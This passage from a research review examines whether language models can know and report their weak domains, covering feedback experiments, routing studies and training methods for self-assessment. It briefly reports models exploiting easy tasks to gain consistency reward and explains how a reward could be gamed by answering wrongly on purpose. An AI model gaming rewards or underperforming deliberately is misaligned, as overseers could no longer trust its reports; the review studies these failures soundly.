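| 2 | 20.6 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 25.4 |
| 5 | 15.5 | 20.4 | 16.7 | 16.3 |
| 15 | 12.3 | 18.8 | 11.8 | 8.7 |

Seeing 15 past answers marked right or wrong improved the predictions of 25 of the 26 models. The same answers without marks helped much less, because the models could hardly tell which ones were right. A line such as "11 of 15 correct" worked as well as all 15 marked answers, so the models apparently learned little from the record except how often they had been right.

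The last column shows the error from copying the hit rate on 15 answers, without using a model. That error is 8.7 points, about what chance would produce in such a small sample. The more accurate models came close to copying the hit rate, while the less accurate ones mostly predicted a higher one. Even when the prompt stated the hit rate, 89% of the predictions that differed from it were higher.

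Kim and Moon also calculated a blended estimate, which the comparison of feedback methods had not included. It starts from other models' average accuracy on a kind of task and moves towards the model's own accuracy as its record grows. The estimate's error was 7.5 points with two answers in the record and 5.8 with fifteen, less than half the error of the models' own predictions.

Two further tests suggest that the models did not relate the record to anything they already knew about themselves. In one, the researchers presented another model's record as the model's own. Predictions moved towards the false record by 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between it and the model's real record, and this happened in all 26 models. Believing the record is reasonable, but a model with a firm idea of its own abilities should have resisted a false one more.

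The other test mixed records from all 13 kinds of task, without naming the kinds. With two answers per kind, the mixed record reduced the error to 14.9 points, compared with 20.6 for two answers from only the kind in question. The mixed record was a better guide to the model's overall accuracy because it contained 26 answers instead of two. The models therefore mainly learned their overall accuracy from short records. With 15 answers per kind, the record of the kind in question was slightly more useful, with an error of 12.3 points compared with 13.6 for the mixed record.

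A firm that has graded a model's answers in every area of law can find the weak areas with a spreadsheet, probably more accurately than these models would. Asking the model would add something only if it could use its results in tenancy law to predict how well it would do in an untested area, such as Danish inheritance law.

### Learning from costly failures

A record of past results could also make a model more selective about which tasks it accepts, even if its predictions stayed poor. Barkan and colleagues offered models nine programming contracts in a row. For each, the model stated its chance of success and either accepted or declined. A correct program earned $1 and an incorrect one cost $1. The researchers kept earlier contracts and their outcomes in the prompt and told the model to treat past failures as a sign of overconfidence.

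Half of the tasks were solvable, so accepting or declining every contract would earn nothing on average, while perfect choices would earn 50 cents per contract. The researchers ran 512 such sequences for each model.

By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half of the offers, and its profit had risen. GPT-4.1 kept accepting nearly as many as before and made about zero profit. The other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more with experience. Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

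The models that earned more had barely improved at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. They had become stricter about which contracts they accepted, which increases profit if a model can already tell them apart a little. Suppose a model accepts ten contracts, five of them solvable, and breaks even. If it declines the five it is least sure of, and four of those are unsolvable, it solves four of the remaining five and earns $3.

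All the models remained overconfident, predicting success on more than half of the contracts even after failing repeatedly. Their decisions were still roughly rational given those predictions. If *p* is the chance of success, the expected profit in dollars is

*p* × 1 − (1 − *p*) × 1 = 2*p* − 1

A contractor who is indifferent to risk would accept any contract with a better than 50% chance of success. The models generally required a higher chance, so a small fall in their stated confidence could push many contracts below their threshold. The evidence that they decided rationally is weaker than it looks, because the researchers fitted the threshold to each model's own choices. The models also wrote the estimate and the decision on the same line, so a model may have chosen a number to suit its decision.

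This experiment shows that some models can learn caution, but it didn't test whether they can discover a domain where they are weak, because all the tasks were in Python. The solvable tasks were ones that every model in the original group had solved, and the unsolvable tasks were ones that none had, so a model could have chosen perfectly with only a sense of what is hard for models in general. The researchers also turned off hidden reasoning. With it on, the models might have learned more from their failures.

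*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether feedback on answers in one domain teaches models something specific to that domain. Fifteen models received such feedback, then bet points on new answers in a related domain and an unrelated one. If they had learned something specific to the first domain, the two sets of bets should have differed. The difference was close to zero for most models and zero to four decimal places for three, which suggests that those three bet the same amount every time. The test may therefore have missed learning that didn't show up in the models' bets.

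### Giving models their own scores

The main experiment in Wang's paper tested whether models act on information about their weak domains. Sixteen models, with 3 billion to 671 billion parameters, first answered questions in eight domains, including arithmetic, logic and social reasoning. A domain counted as weak if the model's accuracy there was below its median across the eight domains. The models then received tasks with two parts, each from a different domain. For each part, they could answer it themselves, use a tool or pass it on.

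confident failure rate = wrong answers the model gave on its own in weak domains / all task parts in weak domains

| Condition | Confident failure rate |
|---|---|
| No information | 60.0% |
| The model sees its own domain scores | 60.5% |
| Scores plus an instruction on how to act | 51.4% |
| An external router enforces the scores | 14.3% |

Showing the models their scores made no measurable difference. Adding the instruction reduced confident failures by 9 points (*p* = 0.0004). This result contradicts the abstract's claim that only the external constraint is effective.

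The paper gives the router's effect as both 76% and 62%. The 76% comes from comparing the first and last rows of the table ((60.0 − 14.3)/60.0). The 62% matches the paper's figures of 562 and 214 silent failures per 1,000 tasks, but Wang does not say which analysis produced them. The 76% may not be a fair comparison, because Wang describes it as covering all three versions of the experiment even though the version without tools had no router condition. About 60% is the safer estimate, since that was the reduction in each of the two versions with a router condition, and other definitions of a weak domain gave 53–61%.

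Missing data makes even that figure uncertain. In one analysis, failed connections to the models left 28% of the task parts without a result. Counting all of those parts as wrong lowered the reduction from 73% to 56%.

### A gap between knowing and doing, or a rule that binds?

Wang concludes that models partly know their weak domains but do not act on that knowledge. The router's success is poor evidence for this, because it follows partly from how confident failures are counted. If the router takes part of a task away from the model, that part cannot count as a confident failure, even if it is never solved. In a simulation where the router took every part in a weak domain, the rate of confident failures fell to zero, as it would have for any model.

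A comparison with routing by confidence has the same problem. A simulated router that passed on the same number of parts, but chose those the model was least confident about, had a confident failure rate of 32%. The domain router's rate was zero because it used the same list of weak domains as the measure.

The share of task parts that someone or something gets right is a fairer measure. In Wang's figures, the models alone got 37% right. The router passed on about half of the parts, and in a sample of 540 such parts, the person or tool that took over was right about 50% of the time. This raised overall success to 47%. But passing on a random half to the same helpers would have given about 44%:

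0.5 × 37% + 0.5 × 50% = 43.5%

By this estimate, only about 4 of the 10 points come from knowing which domains are weak, and the rest come from the helpers being more accurate than the models.

The second condition is better evidence of a gap between knowing and doing, since the models were shown their scores and behaved as before. However, a model told that it gets 40% of spatial questions right may still treat the task as a request for its best answer. When the prompt also told the models how to act, they changed their behaviour somewhat. In the contract experiment, where the prompt stated the cost of failure, Barkan and colleagues found that models' choices largely followed their estimates, but the estimates were wrong.

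Wang also reports a "Knowing-Doing Index", on which 13 of the 16 models supposedly know better than they act:

index = (difference between accuracy with and without betting) − (1 − confident failure rate)

A negative index is supposed to mean that a model has self-knowledge but fails to use it, but the first term compares two accuracies and does not measure self-knowledge. The index also becomes more negative as confident failures become rarer, so a model that never failed would appear to have the largest gap. Wang treats the index as secondary, and it is best ignored.

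A clearer test would state the penalty for failure, show the model its past scores, and ask it to estimate its chance of success on each part before it chooses whether to answer or pass the part on. If the model predicts 40% on a spatial question and answers anyway, although passing it on would give a better expected result, it has failed to act on its own estimate. If it predicts 85% despite a low score on such questions, its estimate doesn't reflect its record. Wang's experiment doesn't show which of these happens. The answer may also differ for newer models, since the experiment dates from early 2026 and Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only leading proprietary model in it.

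## Can training make reports of weak areas reliable?

A record of past results helps a model only while it is in the prompt. A developer could instead change the model's parameters, so that it describes its abilities correctly without a record. The basic recipe has four steps:

1. Measure the model's accuracy in many domains.
2. Write a question about each domain, such as "How many of 100 physics questions would you get right?", with the measured accuracy as the answer.
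3. Train the model to give those answers.
4. Ask about domains that the training left out, and compare the predictions with the model's accuracy there.

A model trained to report its accuracy may simply memorise the figures it was shown, such as that it gets 62% of physics questions right. It is therefore essential to test it on a subject for which it saw no results, such as Danish tenancy law. Training has taught the model something about itself only if it can predict its accuracy there too.

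Researchers have mostly applied the recipe to single questions, where they can easily collect thousands of examples. Kadavath and colleagues did this in 2022 with P(IK). In 2024, Kapoor and colleagues trained models to judge answers and reached the conclusion in their paper's title, *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither study compared the models' problem-solving ability before and after the training.

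### Training can change the ability itself

Suppose a model gets 60% of physics questions right, and its developer trains it to report that figure. If the training lowers its accuracy to 45%, the model still reports 60%, as trained, which is now 15 points too high. Because training can change the ability being reported, a fair test has to measure accuracy again afterward.

Yang and colleagues found much larger changes. Before attempting a question, their models, which had 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, decided whether to solve it or delegate it to a stronger system. To find out which decision was right, the researchers had each model attempt the question five times. A mathematics question counted as solvable if at least one attempt succeeded, but a multiple-choice science question required at least three, because guesses are more likely to be right on multiple-choice questions.

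They compared two ways of training on these decisions. In supervised training, the model learns to reproduce a fixed text, either the bare decision or an explanation followed by the decision. In reinforcement learning, it writes several explanations and decisions of its own for each question. A right decision earns +1 and a wrong one −1, and each reply then becomes more or less likely according to its

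advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If six of eight decisions are right, each right one has an advantage of about 0.6 and each wrong one about −1.7. The method also penalises the model for moving far from its original behaviour.

The researchers scored the decisions with *macro F1*, the average of two F1 values, one for "solve" and one for "delegate":

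F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For "delegate", precision is the share of delegated questions that the model could not have solved, and recall is the share of unsolvable questions that it delegated. A perfect model scores 1, and one that attempts everything scores at most 0.5. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, with decisions scored against the model's ability after training.

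| | Macro F1, mathematics | Original performance kept | Macro F1, science | Original performance kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.51 | 100% | 0.42 | 100% |
| Supervised, bare decision | 0.41 | 13% | 0.31 | 21% |
| Supervised, model's own explanation | 0.65 | 95% | 0.60 | 87% |
| Supervised, stronger model's explanation | 0.64 | 96% | 0.64 | 88% |
| Reinforcement learning | 0.80 | 101% | 0.64 | 102% |

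Training on bare decisions badly damaged most of the models. On average, the six models kept 34% of their performance in mathematics and 20% in science, probably because models trained to reply with one word stop working through problems. In one model that the researchers tracked during training, the decisions increasingly matched the model's original ability while its actual ability fell. A developer who checked the decisions only against the original results would have seen steady progress.

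One way to avoid the problem is LoRA, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of additional ones. It preserved nearly all of the ability in mathematics, but the decisions were worse than with reinforcement learning. For the two models tested, macro F1 was 0.73 and 0.62 with LoRA, compared with 0.84 and 0.85 with reinforcement learning.

After supervised training on a stronger model's explanations, Qwen3-4B judged its overall ability in mathematics better than its ability on individual questions. It chose to solve 82.4% of the questions and could solve 81.8%, which is almost perfect as a report on mathematics as a whole. But only 79% of its individual decisions were right, compared with about 71% for random decisions with the same totals. Reinforcement learning raised the share of correct decisions to 88%.

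### Do the gains carry over to new domains?

The models that Yang and colleagues trained with reinforcement learning also made better decisions in domains they had not trained on.

| Trained on | Tested on | Qwen3-1.7B, before and after | Qwen3-4B, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science | Mathematics | 0.53 → 0.79 | 0.51 → 0.78 |
| Mathematics | Science | 0.46 → 0.63 | 0.42 → 0.51 |
| Mathematics | Programming | 0.36 → 0.64 | 0.41 → 0.57 |
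| Science | Programming | 0.36 → 0.58 | 0.41 → 0.63 |

Before training, both models tried to solve every programming problem. Afterwards, they tried 83–92%, while a single attempt succeeded on 57–68%. Whether the models were still overconfident depends on how many attempts each problem allows.

Much of the improvement in mathematics seems to come from learning which kinds of problem are hard. The test questions came from three collections, ranging from school word problems to a competition for strong students. The researchers shuffled each model's decisions about whether to delegate among the questions within each collection, keeping the number delegated the same. This lowered the scores by only 3 to 10 points out of 100. Qwen3-4B would have scored at least about 0.70 by delegating the right number from each collection, compared with 0.51 before training. This knowledge of whole domains is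 useful, but nearly any model would find the competition harder than the word problems.

Yang and colleagues also looked for knowledge specific to the model. They had each Qwen model and OLMoE, a small model from another developer, attempt 722 programming problems 32 times each. When they controlled for OLMoE's success rate, a Qwen model's decisions still correlated with its own success rate at 0.22 to 0.32. The decisions correlated with OLMoE's success rate at only 0.04 to 0.09 once the Qwen model's own rate was controlled for. This is decent evidence that the decisions reflect more than general difficulty. But OLMoE is a single comparison model, so any difficulty that Qwen models share with most other models but not with OLMoE would count as self-knowledge here. Kim and Moon use the average of many models, which is a stricter control.

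A different method handles the moving target by scoring answers and self-reports together. Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, make many copies of a model, each with small random changes to its parameters. Every copy answers trivia questions and, in separate conversations, says yes or no to whether it knows the answers. The model then moves towards the copies that earned the highest rewards. For each question, the reward is

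reward = 1 if the answer is right + 1 if the yes or no matches whether it was right

If the reward depended only on whether a model's report matched its performance, the model could get full reward by answering everything wrongly and always saying no. Under the combined reward, a deliberate mistake loses as much reward as it gains.

Park and colleagues measure discrimination with

*d*′ = *z*(share of right answers with a yes) − *z*(share of wrong answers with a yes)

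where *z* converts a share into a position on a bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Their figures imply that Qwen2.5 3B at first said yes for 23% of the questions it got right and 15% of those it got wrong. After training, it said yes for 71% and 31%, and *d*′ rose from 0.29 to 1.02. That was slightly above the 0.95 of Claude Sonnet 4.5, a far larger model without this training. The small model's accuracy also rose from 36% to 51%, so the ability it was reporting on had moved a long way.

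The gain carried over to a prompt that was never used in training and simply allowed the model to answer "I don't know". Park and colleagues also report gains on other question sets and in languages other than English. The results are encouraging for factual recall, but the researchers note that judging whether one can reason through a problem may be a different skill.

Varied training data seem to help. Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025), in *Generalization of Fine-Tuned Uncertainty Communication and Metacognition in Large Language Models*, trained models' confidence on exam questions, school mathematics and trivia together. On two subjects absent from the training data, one of their two measures of the area under the curve rose from 0.67 to 0.75 (medical questions) and from 0.59 to 0.68 (common misconceptions). On legal questions it rose only from 0.55 to 0.58, and the other measure fell.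 Training on one of the three sources alone hardly helped with the other two. For instance, training on mathematics changed the first measure from 0.57 to 0.59 on exam questions and from 0.68 to 0.65 on trivia.

Training can also reward a model for being consistent about its limits without checking whether it is right. In the method that Kale and Dhami (2025), in *KnowRL*, propose, a model invents tasks that it considers feasible or infeasible and then judges each one eight times:

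reward = judgements that agree with the majority / all judgements

A model receives a reward of 0.875 when seven out of eight judgements match, whether or not it can do the task. A model that always claims to know Danish tenancy law would receive the full reward. The researchers had to filter out tasks that were too easy to agree on, such as requests for images, because the models had begun to exploit them.

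Llama 3.1 8B's score for consistency rose from 34% to 43%, which the paper describes as a 28% gain, relative to the starting score. The only outside check was a set of answerable and unanswerable questions, on which F1 rose from 56% to 63%. Nobody could answer the unanswerable ones, so the result is little evidence about the limits of this particular model. Kale and Dhami report no test on a held-out domain. Consistency is also a risky target, because *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition* had found that trained confidence on unfamiliar questions tracked consistency more closely than correctness.

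### Leaving out whole kinds of task

Kim and Moon tested the recipe on whole domains. They trained three open models to predict their own accuracy on different kinds of visual task, using measured accuracy as the target. For this experiment, they split their 13 broad kinds of task into 31 narrower ones, dividing counting, for example, into three. They also included 109 image conditions, such as a particular level of blur.

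The researchers divided the broad kinds into four groups and trained each model four times, leaving out a different group each time. A model tested on counting had therefore seen no results for any kind of counting. Each round used about 1,600 prompts. Half asked for an accuracy, and half asked which of two kinds or conditions the model would do better on. Kim and Moon used supervised training with LoRA.

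As a control, they also trained each model on the results of another model with similar overall accuracy but different strengths and weaknesses. In the table, the first column of figures is the average prediction minus the actual accuracy, in percentage points. The second is how often the model correctly chose between two kinds that it had not trained on, weighted by the gap in accuracy.

| Model | Trained on | Overestimate | Correct choices | Partial correlation |
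|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | nothing | +15.6 | 48% | +0.08 |
| | its own results | +2.3 | 53% | −0.49 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash's results | −7.5 | 61% | −0.31 |
| Gemma 4 31B | nothing | +12.8 | 57% | +0.12 |
| | its own results | −0.9 | 48% | −0.11 |
| | GLM-4.6V-Flash's results | −9.1 | 63% | −0.11 |
| GLM-4.6V-Flash | nothing | +14.8 | 50% | −0.01 |
| | its own results | +0.2 | 68% | +0.36 |
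| | Gemma 4 26B's results | +7.6 | 52% | +0.40 |

Training a model on its own results almost removed its overconfidence, even on kinds of task left out of the training. A control experiment showed that the overall level of its predictions came from the scores in the training data. Models predicted too low when trained on a weaker model's results and too high when trained on a stronger model's. The improvement is real but modest, since a developer could get much the same effect by averaging the measured scores and using the average as the prediction for every new kind of task.

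The models did not learn which kinds were harder for them. They chose correctly in 48–68% of cases, while choosing by other models' average accuracy would have been correct in 94–96%. Models trained on another model's results did about as well as those trained on their own, choosing correctly in 52–63% of cases.

After GLM-4.6V-Flash was trained on its own results, its partial correlation, which measures knowledge of a model's own pattern of strengths and weaknesses, rose from about zero to +0.36. But it rose to +0.40 in the control, where GLM was trained on the results of Gemma 4 26B, which tends to be strong where GLM is weak. If training had taught GLM its own pattern, Gemma's results should have lowered the score. Something else must have raised it, perhaps chance, since the rise is not statistically reliable with so few kinds of task. Across all three models, training on a model's own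 results never gave a reliably higher partial correlation than training on another model's.

The image conditions gave a similar result. Before training, the models overestimated their accuracy on damaged or crowded images by 15 to 33 points, and afterwards by 3 to 9. They correctly identified the easier of two conditions in 66–70% of cases, compared with 98% for the average of other models.

This is direct evidence against the simple recipe, but it covers only three models and one training method. Each model also learned from only 21 to 25 kinds of task, while other studies used thousands of single questions. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that reinforcement learning might do better, and Kim and Moon themselves mention Park and colleagues' method as a possible improvement.

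### Better decisions about what to hand off

Training can improve a model's decisions even if the model lacks self-knowledge. Kim and Moon repeated their hand-off simulation, in which a random order of tasks scores 0 and the true order scores 1.

| Order based on | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma 4 31B | GLM-4.6V-Flash | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions before training | 0.62 | 0.16 | −0.48 | 0.10 |
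| Predictions after training on own results | 0.74 | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.59 |
| Predictions after training on another model's results | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Other models' average accuracy | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.84 |

More than four fifths of the rise from 0.10 to 0.59 comes from GLM-4.6V-Flash, which started with the order largely backwards. For the other two models, training on another model's results gave a higher average (0.70) than training on their own (0.52). For all three, a developer would do better to use other models' published results than the model's own predictions.

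These scores are higher than the models' poor choices between two kinds of task might suggest. The hand-off simulation uses the accuracies that the models state, while the earlier test asked them to choose directly. The stated accuracies apparently reflected some of the difficulty that models share, and more of it than the direct choices did.

Training that helps with one decision may not help with another. When a model had to choose the smallest or most compressed image that kept the loss of accuracy within a limit, training it to predict its accuracy did not help. Its choices were still an average of 1.7 size or compression levels from the best one. Training it to predict its loss of accuracy reduced that distance to 1.0 level, compared with 1.2 after training on another model's losses and 0.7 when using other models' average loss. A developer should therefore train a model to predict the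 exact quantity that a decision depends on.

For single questions, Yang and colleagues found a clear practical benefit. Their trained Qwen3-4B handed a model with 235 billion parameters the mathematics questions it predicted it would get wrong. Together the two got 80% right, compared with 69% for the small model alone and 86% for the large one alone. Handing over the same number of questions at random gave 72%, so 8 of the 11 points gained over the small model came from choosing which questions to hand over, and the other 3 came from using the larger model at all.

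### Does a model learn about itself or about models in general?

A model can get better at predicting itself by getting better at predicting models in general. *Evaluating and Improving LLM Self-Modeling* (Zeng, Assis and Wang, 2026) tested this with nine types of question about a model's own behaviour, including how likely it is to answer a given question correctly and whether a change to the prompt would change its answer.

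The score subtracts the accuracy a model could reach without considering the individual case. For example, if edits change a model's answer only 5% of the time, always predicting "no change" is right 95% of the time but scores zero.

Zeng and colleagues trained models with reinforcement learning on data from roughly 100 sources and tested them on four held-out collections. Average scores improved in three families of open models. Training on one type of question often helped with others, though unevenly. Supervised training on the same data did not transfer reliably.

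The researchers then tested for privileged access by having trained models predict each other. Qwen, the stronger model, could predict Llama's behaviour better than Llama could. Another pair, Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B, showed an advantage for self-prediction on one type of question, so the evidence is mixed. Overall, a model's general ability seems to have mattered at least as much as whether it was predicting itself.

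Blandfort and Pawar tried to teach four models about their own behaviour by training them on records of how often they said yes to different kinds of question. All four became better at predicting how often they would say yes to kinds of question left out of the training. But the training also changed how they behaved. Qwen2.5-72B's predictions correlated at 0.85 with its new behaviour and 0.95 with its old behaviour, so it was partly describing how it behaved before the training. Blandfort and Pawar say the same of Llama-3.3-70B, whose behaviour changed most, but their table shows the opposite, with correlations of 0.93 for its new behaviour and 0.74 for its old.

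The training did not consistently improve the models' predictions of their accuracy by subject. Gemma's correlation fell from +0.23 to +0.20, and DeepSeek's from −0.13 to −0.28. But the records contained no accuracy figures, so this shows only that learning about one tendency did not help the models predict another. Models also differ so little in their strengths across MMLU subjects that there was hardly any self-knowledge to gain.

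A second experiment is more relevant to the difference between single answers and whole domains. Blandfort and Pawar used 30,000 examples to train models to predict a simple property of their next reply, as Binder and colleagues had done. Llama's accuracy on new examples rose from 46% to 74%. Its descriptions of how it behaves across many situations hardly improved, and their correlation with its actual behavior was +0.18 before training and +0.19 after.

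Blandfort and Pawar suggest that a model can compute the second word of its next reply while it reads the question, so training only needs to connect that information to the report. But no single computation contains the model's success rate over hundreds of questions, so training can only attach a memorised number to a description of those questions. This would explain why models learn to judge single questions fairly easily but do not learn which unfamiliar domains are hard for them. It is still a hypothesis, and they propose experiments to test it. One would show a model all the questions from a domain at once, ask it to estimate its overall accuracy, and compare that estimate with the average of its estimates for each question.

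### Keeping a report current

A developer may train a model in March to report its accuracy, then release an updated version in June. To stay correct, the reports must reflect changes in accuracy caused by the new data as well as by the training to report.

When training changes a model only slightly, the original measurements of its behaviour may be good enough. Zeng and colleagues periodically repeated their measurements during training and found no significant benefit over using the original figures. They trained with LoRA, which left most of the models' behaviour unchanged, so the result may not apply to a major update.

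*Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that regularly retrains a model's reports about its own answers. The model writes an answer and predicts the scores, from 0 to 9, that a second model will give it on five qualities, such as helpfulness. One phase of training improves both the answer and the prediction. The next phase replaces the predicted scores for the new answers with the second model's actual scores, and trains the model only on the part of the reply that contains the scores. The two phases alternate for 15 cycles, so each correction is based on the model's latest answers.

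Training on only 160 different examples raised the agreement between predicted and real scores from 0.50 to 0.61 (1 is perfect) on one set of open-ended requests, without making the answers worse. A developer could in principle use the same cycle to train a model to predict its accuracy by domain. But Zhang and colleagues' model predicts scores for an answer it has just written, which is much easier than predicting results in a domain before seeing any questions.

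Park and colleagues came closer to testing an update. They taught a small Qwen model the answers to half of a set of questions about invented events, then used ordinary trivia to train it to report whether it knew an answer. Its *d*′ on the questions about invented events rose from 0.20 to 0.65, although it had never practised reporting on them. They take this as evidence that its reports draw on newly acquired knowledge.

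The published figures suggest a less useful result. The trained model got 51.09% of the questions right, and its yes or no matched the outcome for 48.97% of them. A model that always said no would have matched for 48.91%. Given the positive *d*′, these two match rates can be that close only if the trained model said yes for very few questions, at most about 3% of those it got right. It may have ranked the questions slightly better than before, but it denied knowing the answer to almost every question in a subject where it got about half of them right.

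The order of training also matters, because the model learned the new facts before it learned to report on its knowledge, while a regular update would add facts afterwards. The test with Danish statutes proposed earlier would cover regular updates if the model had first learned to report its accuracy. If its accuracy in Danish law then rose but its reported accuracy did not, every update would require another round of measurement and training.

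### Putting internal signals into words

The most promising approach may be to train a model to report information it already has. The answer probabilities that Kim and Moon measured reflect a model's own strengths and weaknesses better than its stated predictions do, so a developer could try to train the model to base those predictions on its answer probabilities.

Kim and Moon made a first attempt with Qwen3.5-9B. They showed it five of its earlier answers to one kind of task, without saying which were right, and trained it to state its accuracy on that kind. Across image conditions, its predictions followed its own pattern of accuracy more closely than after training on other models' accuracy (the partial correlation was 0.16 higher, with a 95% interval of 0.05 to 0.29). But a different model trained to predict Qwen's accuracy from the same five answers did about as well. Qwen may therefore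 have used visible signs of trouble in its answers that any reader could learn to spot. Across kinds of task, neither model's predictions showed this effect.

One small experiment cannot settle whether the approach works. A stronger version might reward a model for reports that match its own answer probabilities over many practice questions, then test it on domains it had not practiced. It would need the same control, in which a second model receives the first model's answers.

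### Statements written by developers

A developer could also test a model in many domains and train it to repeat the results, such as "I got 62% of 120 questions on Danish tenancy law right in June 2026". The earlier experiments with copied scores and shifted years suggest that models can handle such statements.

This approach doesn't require self-knowledge, and it may be the most dependable option for domains that the developer has tested. Its accuracy depends on how well and how recently the developer measured each domain. Kim and Moon scored predictions only for kinds of task that were left out of the training, so their results don't show how faithfully models repeat the developer's figures after training.

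A good test would include some deliberately false scores. If the model repeated them as readily as the true ones, users would know that its statements were only as reliable as the developer's latest measurements. The test should also cover neighbouring subjects, since a model that learns it is weak in Danish tenancy law might wrongly lower its estimate for Danish tax law. It should also check whether the model acts on what it reports, because Wang's models did not change their behaviour after seeing their own scores. A developer would therefore probably have to train the model to act on the score as well as report it, so that a model that reports 62% on tenancy law also suggests having a lawyer check its answer.
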